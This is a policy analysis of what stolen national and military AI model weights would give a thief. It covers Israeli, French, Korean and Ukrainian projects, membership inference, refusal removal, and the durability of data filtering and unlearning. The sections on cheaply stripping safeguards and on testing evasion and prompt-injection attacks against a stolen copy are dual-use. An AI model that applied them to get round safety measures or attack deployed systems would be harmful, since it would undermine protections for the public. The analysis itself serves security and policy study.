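| Unit 8200's Arabic model, Israel | Training on intercepted communications | Security sources and the project's lead confirm it; use unknown |
| Mistral models for the French armed forces | Training on defence data | Mistral has announced it; no finished model described in public |
| GenIAl, French armed forces | General models, probably with retrieval | In use |
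| Mistral Medium in the French civil service | General model | Trial planned until June 2026 |
| Compressed A.X K1 for the Korean forces | General model, perhaps with further training | Models exist; the extra training is unconfirmed |
| Siaivo, Ukraine | Training on state records | In development |
| Mistral models for Luxembourg's army | Probably a general model | Agreement signed; first uses internal |

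### Unit 8200's model of spoken Arabic

*Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian, reports that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic surveillance unit, was building a large language model. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the project existed. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as its lead, told a Tel Aviv conference in 2024 that the team had tried to gather all the Arabic data the state had ever held. A single source put the size of the collection at 100 billion words. The army was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether anyone had started using it. The army didn't answer their specific questions.

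The 100 billion words probably include a lot besides phone calls. At 500 words per conversation, they would make up 200 million conversations, but the journalists write of millions. They also say that only part of the text came from surveillance, which fits Sayedoff's description.

The army wanted everyday talk because so little of it is written down. Sayedoff said the available models could handle only standard Arabic, which is used in newspapers and official letters, and not the dialects people speak. One security source said that even a call in which someone says they are waiting outside a school was "gold" for training. Training on such calls gives the weights an ability with spoken Arabic that most national models lack and free models may not match. Another intelligence service that listens to Palestinian phones could have gained a good deal from a copy in 2024, though the advantage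 has probably shrunk as general models have improved.

A hostile service might also want the conversations themselves. Former Unit 8200 soldiers have testified that they looked for information on civilians' debts, illnesses and sexual orientation that could be used for blackmail, and another country or a criminal group could use it the same way. A thief would be unlikely to get much of this from the weights, apart from names, phone numbers and phrases that recur in thousands of messages.

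An armed group under surveillance could use the model to work out which of its channels the army had tapped, by testing whether the model had trained on messages the group sent over each one. The US standards agency NIST calls this test membership inference in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Short, ordinary messages would give a weak signal, and a negative result would not show that a channel was secure. But even a few strong matches would be very useful to a group that relies on one channel.

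The trained model may be only part of the system. Sources told the journalists that the army wanted quick answers to questions about particular people. A language model can't reliably recall from its weights whether two people once met, so officers would probably need to connect it to a searchable store of intercepts. Ori Goshen, co-head of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, some of whose employees worked on the project as reservists, said the main benefit of such models was that officers could question data scattered across many sources and get an answer in plain language. If the army built the system that way, the most revealing part would be the store, which a thief would not get by stealing the weights.

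According to the investigation, the CIA also has a chatbot for analysing open-source information, and British intelligence agencies are developing their own language models. The investigation doesn't cover what the British agencies trained them on.

### France's agreements with Mistral

In January 2025, before the French ministry had signed any agreement, the head of its AI agency AMIAD, Bertrand Rondepierre, told a parliamentary committee that the ministry's data were confidential and could not circulate freely (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025). The agency therefore could not leave all the work to outside companies. He also said that few of Mistral's other customers worked on satellite images or on hyperspectral images, which record many more bands of light than ordinary photographs.

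AMIAD and Mistral signed a first agreement that March. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025), it covered research on robotics, models that handle both images and text, and models small enough to run inside equipment. The announcement did not mention training on classified documents.

The second agreement, which the ministry concluded in December 2025 for three years, comes closer to training on defence data. It also covers public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. Mistral said it would fine-tune models on defence data and run them on France's own infrastructure, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. That would put some defence data into the models' weights. Neither party has said publicly how secret the data is.

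The ministry also bought a classified supercomputer, Asgard, to train and specialise models and to process confidential data at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris. The trade publication Army Recognition says the machine has no connection to outside networks, so engineers with security clearance can train models on raw operational recordings (Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race*). The article's examples are mostly systems that recognise targets in camera, infrared and radar images. A thief could use the weights of such a model to find out which vehicles or ships it recognises well and which it recognises poorly, but couldn't read a confidential memo out of it.

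*Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the ministry was using Mistral's technology to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run Pendragon, an experimental unit of robots. A general model with access to a database could do the first two, so these uses don't show that Mistral has fine-tuned anything on secrets. If it has, each use would interest a different thief. A company bidding for French contracts, or a foreign arms exporter competing with France, would want to know the prices and concessions in past contracts. A foreign navy would care more about the planners' priorities than about any single plan. Anyone who expected to face the robots would want to study their behaviour.

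Under the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), the French state's digital directorate arranged to test Mistral's proprietary models in several government products until June 2026. The trial's stated purpose does not include training on government files. LeMagIT reports that Luxembourg's army signed an agreement with Mistral in June 2025 for two contracts worth €44 million over five years. Mistral's head told Paperjam that defence work there would start with internal equipment and productivity. Copies of the models used in either country would be worth little more than copies of Mistral's commercial models.

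### Compressed models for Korea's forces

South Korea's defence ministry signed an agreement with SK Telecom in May 2026. SK Telecom said it would compress A.X K1 and its successor, A.X K2, and train them further on defence-specific data. But the announcement's list of joint tasks refers to "publicly available defense data", and the stated purpose is to make defence administration more efficient. If the data is public, the extra training would add little that a foreign service couldn't collect itself, though the choice of documents could still reveal the ministry's priorities.

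According to Money Today's *SKT unveils second-generation DOKPA model* (2026), by late July SKT had worked with the defence ministry to make three quantised models based on A.X K1 for the army, navy, air force and marines. OhmyNews lists the use of the newer A.X K2 in defence among the strengths that the government's evaluation recognised, but the military models reported so far come from the older model.

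Anyone can download A.X K1 and quantise it, so a thief would gain almost nothing from the military copies if SK Telecom only quantised them. North Korea, the most likely thief, would want them only if SK Telecom had also trained them on the ministry's internal material, or if North Korea needed the exact version that South Korean officers use. Money Today doesn't report whether SK Telecom has done that training.

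### Ukraine's records from 90 institutions

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation is developing its national model, Siaivo, with the mobile operator Kyivstar by further training Google's open-weight Gemma. More than 90 state institutions are supplying material, including court records, regional archives and documents about Russia's actions during the invasion, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine collects materials from more than 90 government agencies*. The ministry's *Siaivo* (2026) lists defence among the intended uses, alongside public services, business and education. The ministry planned a trial version for 2026.

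It is less clear where the records will go. The partners said the project would store and process sensitive national data within Ukraine, according to Total Telecom's *Kyivstar, Google to build sovereign Ukrainian LLM*. But razomua.media reports that the model will be trained abroad, on processors supplied by Google, and then moved to Ukrainian data centres. Both statements can be true if the developers leave the sensitive files out of this round of training. The first version would then contain few secrets, and the ministry could add confidential files later, through further training inside Ukraine or through retrieval.

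Much of the material isn't secret. Ukraine already publishes most court decisions with names removed, and school textbooks have no intelligence value. The documents about the invasion are more sensitive. Russian intelligence would most want the names of witnesses, and failing that, it would want to know which places and military units the documents cover in most detail. NIST uses the term property inference for learning such general facts about a training set without recovering any one record. Russia could use it to learn what Ukraine can prove about the war and where it has little evidence.

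Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation is also developing smaller models, including one that will help to draft court decisions. Beyond.pl, a Polish company, will provide the computing power to train them, according to the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* (2026). Litigants might gain the most from a copy of the court model. They could privately test different ways of presenting a case until the draft came out in their favour, without needing to extract any training data.

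### Learning how an official system behaves

The court model is an example of a system whose weights would be valuable even if its developers had trained it entirely on public text. NIST's catalogue sorts attackers by how much they know about their target. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. A white-box attacker knows the whole system. Most government models sit on internal networks, where outsiders can't even send inputs, so a copy of the weights takes the attacker from almost no knowledge to something close to white-box. (NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, which the thief doesn't get.)

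NIST distinguishes several methods such an attacker might use. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, for example by changing an image so that a classifier misses a vehicle. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will later read. Attackers can attempt both without the weights, but a private copy of the model lets them test beforehand which attacks work.

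How much this is worth depends partly on whether anyone checks the output. +972 Magazine's earlier reporting on Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people as suspected militants, suggests there may be little checking. The army knew that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong, yet sources said soldiers treated its results "as if it were a human decision". Lavender is a different kind of system from a chatbot, but officers who defer to a program pass on its mistakes, including any that an enemy has learned to cause.

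A stolen model is also more useful to an attacker the longer that version stays in use. The French ministry regularly replaces the models behind GenIAl, so what an attacker learned from a stolen copy would soon be out of date. A model built into a robot or a ship may run unchanged for years, because the military has to test every replacement.

The attacker also may not need to steal a model, because attacks that work on one model often work on a similar one, which NIST calls transferability. Mistral has published Large 4, and SK Telecom has published both A.X models, so a foreign intelligence service can test attacks on a model similar to the one French or Korean officials use. A stolen copy becomes more useful as private training makes the officials' model differ more from the public one.

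### Could the thief take the documents instead?

A thief who can reach the weights can often reach the files too, and the files are better because they are complete, dated and free of invented paragraphs. During training, the computer reads the files while it adjusts the weights, so both have to be in the same place. The case for taking the files is stronger with retrieval, because the weights contain none of them. Stealing an official's password would then be more useful than copying the model, since the system would answer the thief's questions from the real files.

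Israel's intercepts suggest that the documents may even be easier to steal than the model. The unit had stored an enormous number of recorded calls in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, according to a Guardian report summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of its services after the press revealed the arrangement. Goshen said that a security agency has to run its AI on an internal system disconnected from other networks. A thief could therefore have had a better chance of getting the calls from a commercial cloud abroad than from the model.

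The argument weakens after training, because the weights are copied to wherever the model is used, while the archive usually stays where it is. Four branches of the Korean forces are due to use SK Telecom's compressed models, so there will probably be copies in several places. Kurosaki notes that in an April 2023 trial, the American, British and Australian militaries connected their drones and retrained the drones' AI models during flight. Someone who recovers a crashed drone may find weights that reflect what its sensors recorded, but not the archive of recordings.

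A model's weights are also smaller than its training text. Arabic letters take two bytes each in UTF-8, so 100 billion words come to roughly 1.1 terabytes, and the original recordings would be far larger. If Unit 8200's model had 70 billion parameters, which is a guess, the file would be 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. On a network that limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying the weights would take about a day and a half, while copying the text would take nearly two weeks.

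Sometimes a single file of weights also combines records that no one person is allowed to see together. A clerk at one of Ukraine's 90 institutions can copy that institution's archive, but an administrator of the finished model has traces of all 90. Similarly, if a law requires an agency to destroy personal records after five years, a model trained in the third year may still contain some of them in the sixth, when the original files can no longer be stolen.

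## Does a version without safeguards add anything?

If a developer has already published a model, a stolen copy without safeguards adds very little, because anyone can download the public version and cheaply remove most of its safeguards. The stolen copy can be worth more if the developer never published the model, kept dangerous material out of the public version's training, or made that version forget it. Even then, the thief gains only if no free model offers the same help.

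### Where safeguards sit

Before training, a developer can remove documents it doesn't want the model to learn from, such as papers on making viruses more infectious. After the general training, it can teach the model to refuse harmful requests. If it runs the model as a service, it can also use other programs to check requests and answers, and have staff close the accounts of people who misuse it.

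| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens when someone steals the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | In what the weights lack | The gap comes with the file, and the thief has to fill it |
| Refusal training | In the weights | It comes with the file, but the thief can remove it cheaply |
| Filters and monitoring | In software and staff around the model | They stay with the owner |

A pre-mitigation variant, saved before the developer added safeguards, therefore spares the thief only the work of removing the refusals.

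Developers keep a "helpful-only" version of a model for testing, because they can't measure what the model can do if it refuses to answer. This version is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse.

### Refusal training in published weights

Refusal training gives very little protection once the weights are public. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, calls it "often easily reversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). OpenAI came to the same conclusion about its own model, gpt-oss. Before its release in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without making it worse at general tasks, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They also note that versions without refusals already circulate for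 many open-weight models.

A published model's test scores can mislead. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed the refusals and trained it further, it passed the human expert baseline. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from better use of a web browser, so much of the ability was already in the weights that anyone could download. Comparing only the two scores would therefore exaggerate how much more capable the unreleased version was.

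Some free models already refuse very little. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Public versions that never saw the dangerous material

Data filtering is harder to undo because the thief has to teach the model something it never learned. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to weapons-related biology, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent suspicious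 documents from the final stage to a second program, which let the harmless ones through. Running that program took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on questions about weapons-related biology without answer choices. They also resisted an attempt to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

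That defence looks cheap to undo. The four attacks of this kind took about 17 hours in total on two data-centre chips, or 17 × 2 ÷ 4 = 8.5 chip-hours each. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, round this up to ten hours at $5 an hour, or $50, and conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. That may be slightly optimistic, since O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant when the attacks ended, but they also say that a few thousand more steps would cost very little.

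The larger obstacle may be the training material. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 biology documents that other researchers had assembled as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text. Producing that collection and its test questions cost more than $200,000. Gathering text on real weapons would take more expertise, and nobody knows how good the text would have to be. So an unfiltered version could save a thief who lacks specialists a lot of work, while a state with its own weapons scientists could probably manage without it.

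Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave but hardly affected predictions for other proteins. This loss of accuracy grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 in chip time for the largest model. The experiment tested the best case for an attacker, who had exactly the data the developers had removed.

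A finer filter produces more ignorance, but that doesn't necessarily make the ignorance last. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They measured the effect as:

slowdown = computing power spent on the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs to be equally good at medicine

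The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had a slowdown of about 7,000, meaning it had roughly as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30. But slowdown measures how little medical knowledge a model has, and a model with very little can still learn quickly.

Light filtering of training data may achieve almost nothing. OpenAI removed roughly half of several biology data sets when training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the cut.

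A thief can benefit from this only if an unfiltered version exists. A developer that filters before training usually doesn't make one, because that would mean paying for a second training run. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model for research and published it. I doubt that many national programmes would use scarce chips to train a second model they didn't intend to release.

Newer methods could change that by producing both versions in one training run. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to steer what a model learns about a chosen subject into a reserved set of weights, which the developer can then erase. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a similar approach, tested on models of up to 5 billion parameters. One model kept virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language apart from its general knowledge, so that a developer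 could offer different abilities to different users. A national developer could publish the reduced model and give the full one to its health ministry or cyber agency. The full model would then be worth stealing for the part the public never received, unless a better free model covered the same subject.

### Public versions made to forget

A developer can also train a finished model to forget a subject, which researchers call unlearning. Here the fuller version does exist, as the checkpoint from just before unlearning. But a thief would rarely need it, because the forgotten knowledge usually comes back after a little more training.

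Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried making the model forget throughout its training. They also used medicine as the substitute subject, and removed the most medical 20 per cent of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, using some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. These are the results for their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters.

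| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then forgetting after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with forgetting during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Forgetting during training was far more durable than the alternatives, and its lead over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at about 1 billion. The protection is still thin in absolute terms, because an attacker needed only a ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens the model trained on. This measure somewhat overstates the attacker's success, since a model can become good at predicting the wording of medical papers before it can answer medical questions. When the attack ended, the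 model still did worse on medical tests than the one with document filtering alone.

These experiments suggest that whether there is anything to steal depends on how the developer keeps a subject out of the public version. A developer that makes a finished model forget the subject has a more complete checkpoint, but the knowledge is so easy to restore to the public version that the checkpoint adds little. If the developer instead suppresses the subject from the start of training, the public version is harder to repair, but no checkpoint contains the missing knowledge.

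All of this evidence comes from small models and harmless subjects. The trends with size favour the developers, but nobody has shown publicly that they hold for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists expense, filter mistakes and damage to data quality as problems with filtering a full-sized training set.

### Models that were never published

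A thief has to steal an unpublished model whether or not it has safeguards. A stolen copy that refuses requests is worth nearly as much as one that doesn't, because the thief can remove the refusals.

A version that the developer has deliberately made more dangerous is different. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further on biology and on cyberattack exercises, using OpenAI's own methods, to estimate what an attacker could achieve with it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that the company made these versions for internal testing and is not releasing them. Somebody who stole one would get the result of that work without having to do it. Running this kind of test before publishing a model is responsible, but a national developer that did so would create a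 file more useful to an attacker than anything it planned to release.

### Is a trailing model dangerous without safeguards?

In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues found that a version of gpt-oss trained to be as dangerous as possible added little to what was already available. In biology, it did worse than the company's closed model o3 on every internal test except one, where it led by a point. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices make known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss was slightly ahead of the Chinese open-weight models of the time in biology, but on most tests some free model already came close to the released version. The true lead was probably smaller, because the researchers hadn't given the Chinese models the same extra training.

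OpenAI had an interest in this result because it was deciding whether to publish. Tests run with SecureBio, an independent biosecurity organisation, were slightly less reassuring. In those tests, the worst-case versions did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

The cyber results were more reassuring in 2025 than they are now. Extra training barely improved gpt-oss on hacking exercises, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. A year later, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 separate cyber tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20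 hours, it got as far as a closed model from seven months earlier.

AISI therefore puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so completing the steps doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. When the British and American testers later examined Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

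Neither analysis included national models from outside China. Most of those models are weaker than GLM-5.2, so they probably trail by more than seven months, although a model can be better at one kind of task than its general scores suggest. A weaker model without safeguards could still help a criminal with ordinary attacks, but so could GLM-5.2, at an estimated cost of $46 for a long simulated attack.

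For biology, the most direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The experiment used a harmless virus. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

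Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3) and generally got further through each task. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

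So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also tested beginners, and a trained biologist might benefit much more from the same models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, though good answers to an expert's questions may not help a novice much if they can't tell whether the cells look healthy.

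The strongest national models of late 2026 are probably about as good as the frontier models of summer 2025, which the trial's participants used. A novice with an unsafeguarded copy of one of these national models might therefore get about the same modest help. The trial doesn't show how much the frontier models of late 2026 would help.

Wallace and colleagues also warn about comparing each model only with those already available, because each release in a series could add very little while together they bring free models to a dangerous level. This matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to publish a model, but it gives a thief no extra reason to steal a national one.

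### What national developers have disclosed

Mistral has come closest to disclosing a version without safeguards. It plans to give security experts and government authorities a less restricted Large 4, but hasn't said in detail which safeguards that version lacks. Other national developers have said little publicly and have little reason to list their internal versions, so some may well keep or share versions without safeguards and not disclose it.

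Korean disclosures cover the safety of particular models, and the public summaries don't mention versions without safeguards. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that the science ministry tested Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, which got better safety scores than older models from Meta and Mistral. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged about 94 on two safety tests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Releases Korea's Largest 75 Billion Parameter 'K-EXAONE 2.0'*. (The headline's 75 billion is presumably a slip for 750 billion.) Good scores on such tests show that a model behaves well as released, but the ministry would need a version without refusals to find out what the model could do for somebody who had removed them.

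The Swiss developers keep less secret. They published the base model and intermediate checkpoints for the original Apertus, so anyone who wanted a version from before the safety training could download it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), their report on the successor to the 2025 models, acknowledges that users can remove the safety behaviour through further training. It also notes that outside organisations evaluated the models before release.

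## What if a trailing programme later approaches the frontier?

A hacker who gets into a national developer's network could copy today's weights, or stay hidden and wait for better ones. Waiting makes more sense if the programme might catch up. A copied model stays as it is while other developers publish stronger ones, so a model that trails the free ones in 2026 will trail them by more in 2028. A hacker who still has access then could copy whatever the developer has built by that time.

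Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a developer's systems in 2026, and the developer reaches the frontier two years later. By then the 2026 weights are nearly useless, apart from any sensitive data in them. But if the service still has an administrator's password, hidden software or a recruited engineer, it can take the new model the week training ends, before anyone outside knows how good it is.

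Keeping access for that long is difficult but possible. The hackers in SK Telecom's network, one of the three teams left in Korea's national contest, stayed for years. But passwords expire, and replacing a server removes anything hidden on it. A recruited engineer may keep access longer, because engineers get new passwords when they move to a new project.

### Training stolen weights further

Today's weights could still pay off without lasting access if the thief has more chips than the owner. Further training can add a lot, as the last three weeks of work on Mistral's Large 4 showed. A thief with ten times Mistral's chips might have gone further. But that thief could also have spent the chips on improving a free model, so the gain is a difference:

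gain = ability reached from the stolen weights − ability reached from the best free model with the same chips

GLM-5.3 was free and well ahead of the Large 4 preview, so stealing the preview would have made sense only if it had much more room to improve. It may have had that room, because a model straight out of general training has had little or no reinforcement learning, and its test scores are a poor guide to how good it could become. A published model has usually had all the later training its developer could afford, which may leave less to gain. The best target would be a very large base model from a developer that had good data but too few chips to finish training it.

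Even then the thief is guessing, because nobody knows how far a model can improve until someone has paid for further training. Free base models are also available, such as the one DeepSeek published alongside V3 in December 2024. Stealing a trailing model would be more worthwhile if Chinese companies stopped giving their models away.

### Korea's 4.7 trillion won

South Korea is funding an attempt to catch up. Its science ministry started the national contest in 2025, aiming to reach about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best systems, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. The leader had 63 points in Artificial Analysis's August scores, so the target would have been about 60. Motif's model reached 75 per cent of the leader's score, and those of the three teams still in the contest reached between 49 and 59 per cent.

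In August the ministry claimed that the gap between Korea's best model and the leader had narrowed by three points. On 2 October the second vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that "the gap has widened" since Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April. The August claim is weaker because it relied on Motif's eliminated model and probably on two versions of the index. Ryu gave no figure and was defending a much larger budget, but his claim fits the UK AI Security Institute's warning that free models might not soon match the large jump that closed models made in April.

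Ryu also credited the contest with helping a Korean model reach third place in the Artificial Analysis rankings. He probably meant third among countries, a position France took four days later.

The ministry's answer is a separate programme for frontier models. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the government planned to invest 4.7 trillion won in return for shares, possibly in a new company set up with the country's leading developers. Private investors would have to match the state's money. About 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won to training data.

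The 2027 budget, which the National Assembly passed on 2 December, includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The same three items came to 4.675 trillion won in the September proposal, based on figures in 서 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. So the frontier programme probably kept almost all of its proposed funding. It is hard to be certain because the ministry published only about two pages on the final budget, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*.

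The new cluster's 10,000 chips are ten times what the ministry had promised each of the contest's two finalists for 2027. Nvidia claims that a Rubin chip trains models about three and a half times as fast as a chip from the previous generation, so the cluster could do roughly 35 times as much training as a finalist's. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips. With 10,000 newer ones, a Korean team could plausibly build a model at least as good, but the American company xAI already had about 200,000 Nvidia chips at one site in 2025.

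Timing is another difficulty. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the programme is due to start in March 2027, and the developers will then need months to install the chips, run experiments and train a large model. Finishing a model before 2028 would be fast. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told Lee that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

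The programme could also meet its goal and still produce nothing worth stealing. Nam describes that goal as competing with the leading Chinese open models, and a thief would gain no capability from a Korean model that only equalled them. President Lee Jae Myung set a higher goal in November, when he told parliament that Korea's own model should reach "world-leading performance" and called it a national strategic asset, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026). A model that good would be worth stealing if Korea kept it private. The contest teams published their weights, but shareholders who want a return have a reason to keep a model's weights private.

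Success would also make the model more valuable to anyone who wants to attack its users. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects that if a frontier model emerges, Korean companies and public institutions will prefer it to the contest's models. A thief with a copy could then test attacks on a system that much of the country used.

### Other plans, and DeepSeek's example

Europe, Japan and the Gulf states have plans on a similar or larger scale, though many are for computing power rather than a particular model. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government would put about a trillion yen over five years into a new company involving SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which would build a model with around a trillion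 parameters.

The Emirati company G42 and OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and Saudi Arabia's Humain later said it planned to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips. These sites may mostly serve foreign customers. If OpenAI runs its own models in Abu Dhabi, hackers already have a reason to break in, and they could also notice any Emirati model in the same buildings.

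DeepSeek, a developer from outside the leading group, closed most of the gap. It published its first models in November 2023, and in January 2025 its R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), attributes this partly to better methods, including distillation. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The RAND report cites an outside estimate of about $1.6 billion for all the company's servers.

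Korea's programme has more than twice that sum in state money alone, so a lack of money need not keep it from the frontier. But DeepSeek was chasing the frontier of 2024, which was cheaper to reach, and it was a private company whose owner, a hedge fund, had been buying chips and hiring engineers for years. DeepSeek also didn't quite reach the frontier, and in late April 2026 its best model was still eight points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

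An intruder who broke into DeepSeek in November 2023 and stayed for 14 months would have gained little from R1's weights, because DeepSeek published them the day it announced the model. The intruder would have had the finished weights before everyone else only for the few weeks between the end of training and the release.

DeepSeek came close to the frontier, but CNAS knew of no state-backed model from other countries that had. It seems reasonable to guess that a well-funded programme with its own chips has a one in ten chance of getting close within two or three years. Most national programmes have a much smaller chance.

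### What lasting access is worth

A thief deciding whether to stay inside a trailing developer could multiply three numbers:

expected value = chance of catching up × chance that access lasts until then × value of the model then

In the table, 100 is the value of a copy of the best model from a leading American laboratory. The other numbers are invented, and each row changes the starting case as described in the first column.

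| Case | Catches up | Access lasts | Value then | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 20% | 100 | 2 |
| Small university project | 2% | 20% | 100 | 0.4 |
| Very well-funded programme | 30% | 20% | 100 | 6 |
| Developer searches for intruders often | 10% | 5% | 100 | 0.5 |
| Thief has recruited an engineer | 10% | 50% | 100 | 5 |
| Model only slightly beats the free ones | 10% | 20% | 20 | 0.4 |
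| Everything favours the thief | 30% | 50% | 100 | 15 |
| Nothing does | 2% | 5% | 20 | 0.02 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 750, so the answer depends almost entirely on the programme and how well it looks for intruders. Government spending raises a programme's chance of catching up. If 4.7 trillion won raised that chance from 2 to 10 per cent, the developer would have to cut the chance that an intruder's access lasts to a fifth of what it was to keep the expected value the same.

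An intruder's chance of keeping access falls quickly with time. If the chance of staying undiscovered is 90 per cent each month, the chance of lasting 18 months is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15 per cent. At 95 per cent a month it is about 40 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is under 2 per cent. A modest improvement in detection therefore makes waiting much less attractive.

A move to new machines would also make it harder for an intruder to keep access. If Korea sets up a new company with its own data centre, hidden software on SK Telecom's or LG's servers would probably stay behind. But the staff, their laptops and much of their code would move, and an intruder could use them to get into the new systems. Strictly, the second number should be the chance that access lasts in the cases where the programme catches up. That chance could be lower than average, because a programme on that scale would probably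 have hired more security staff.

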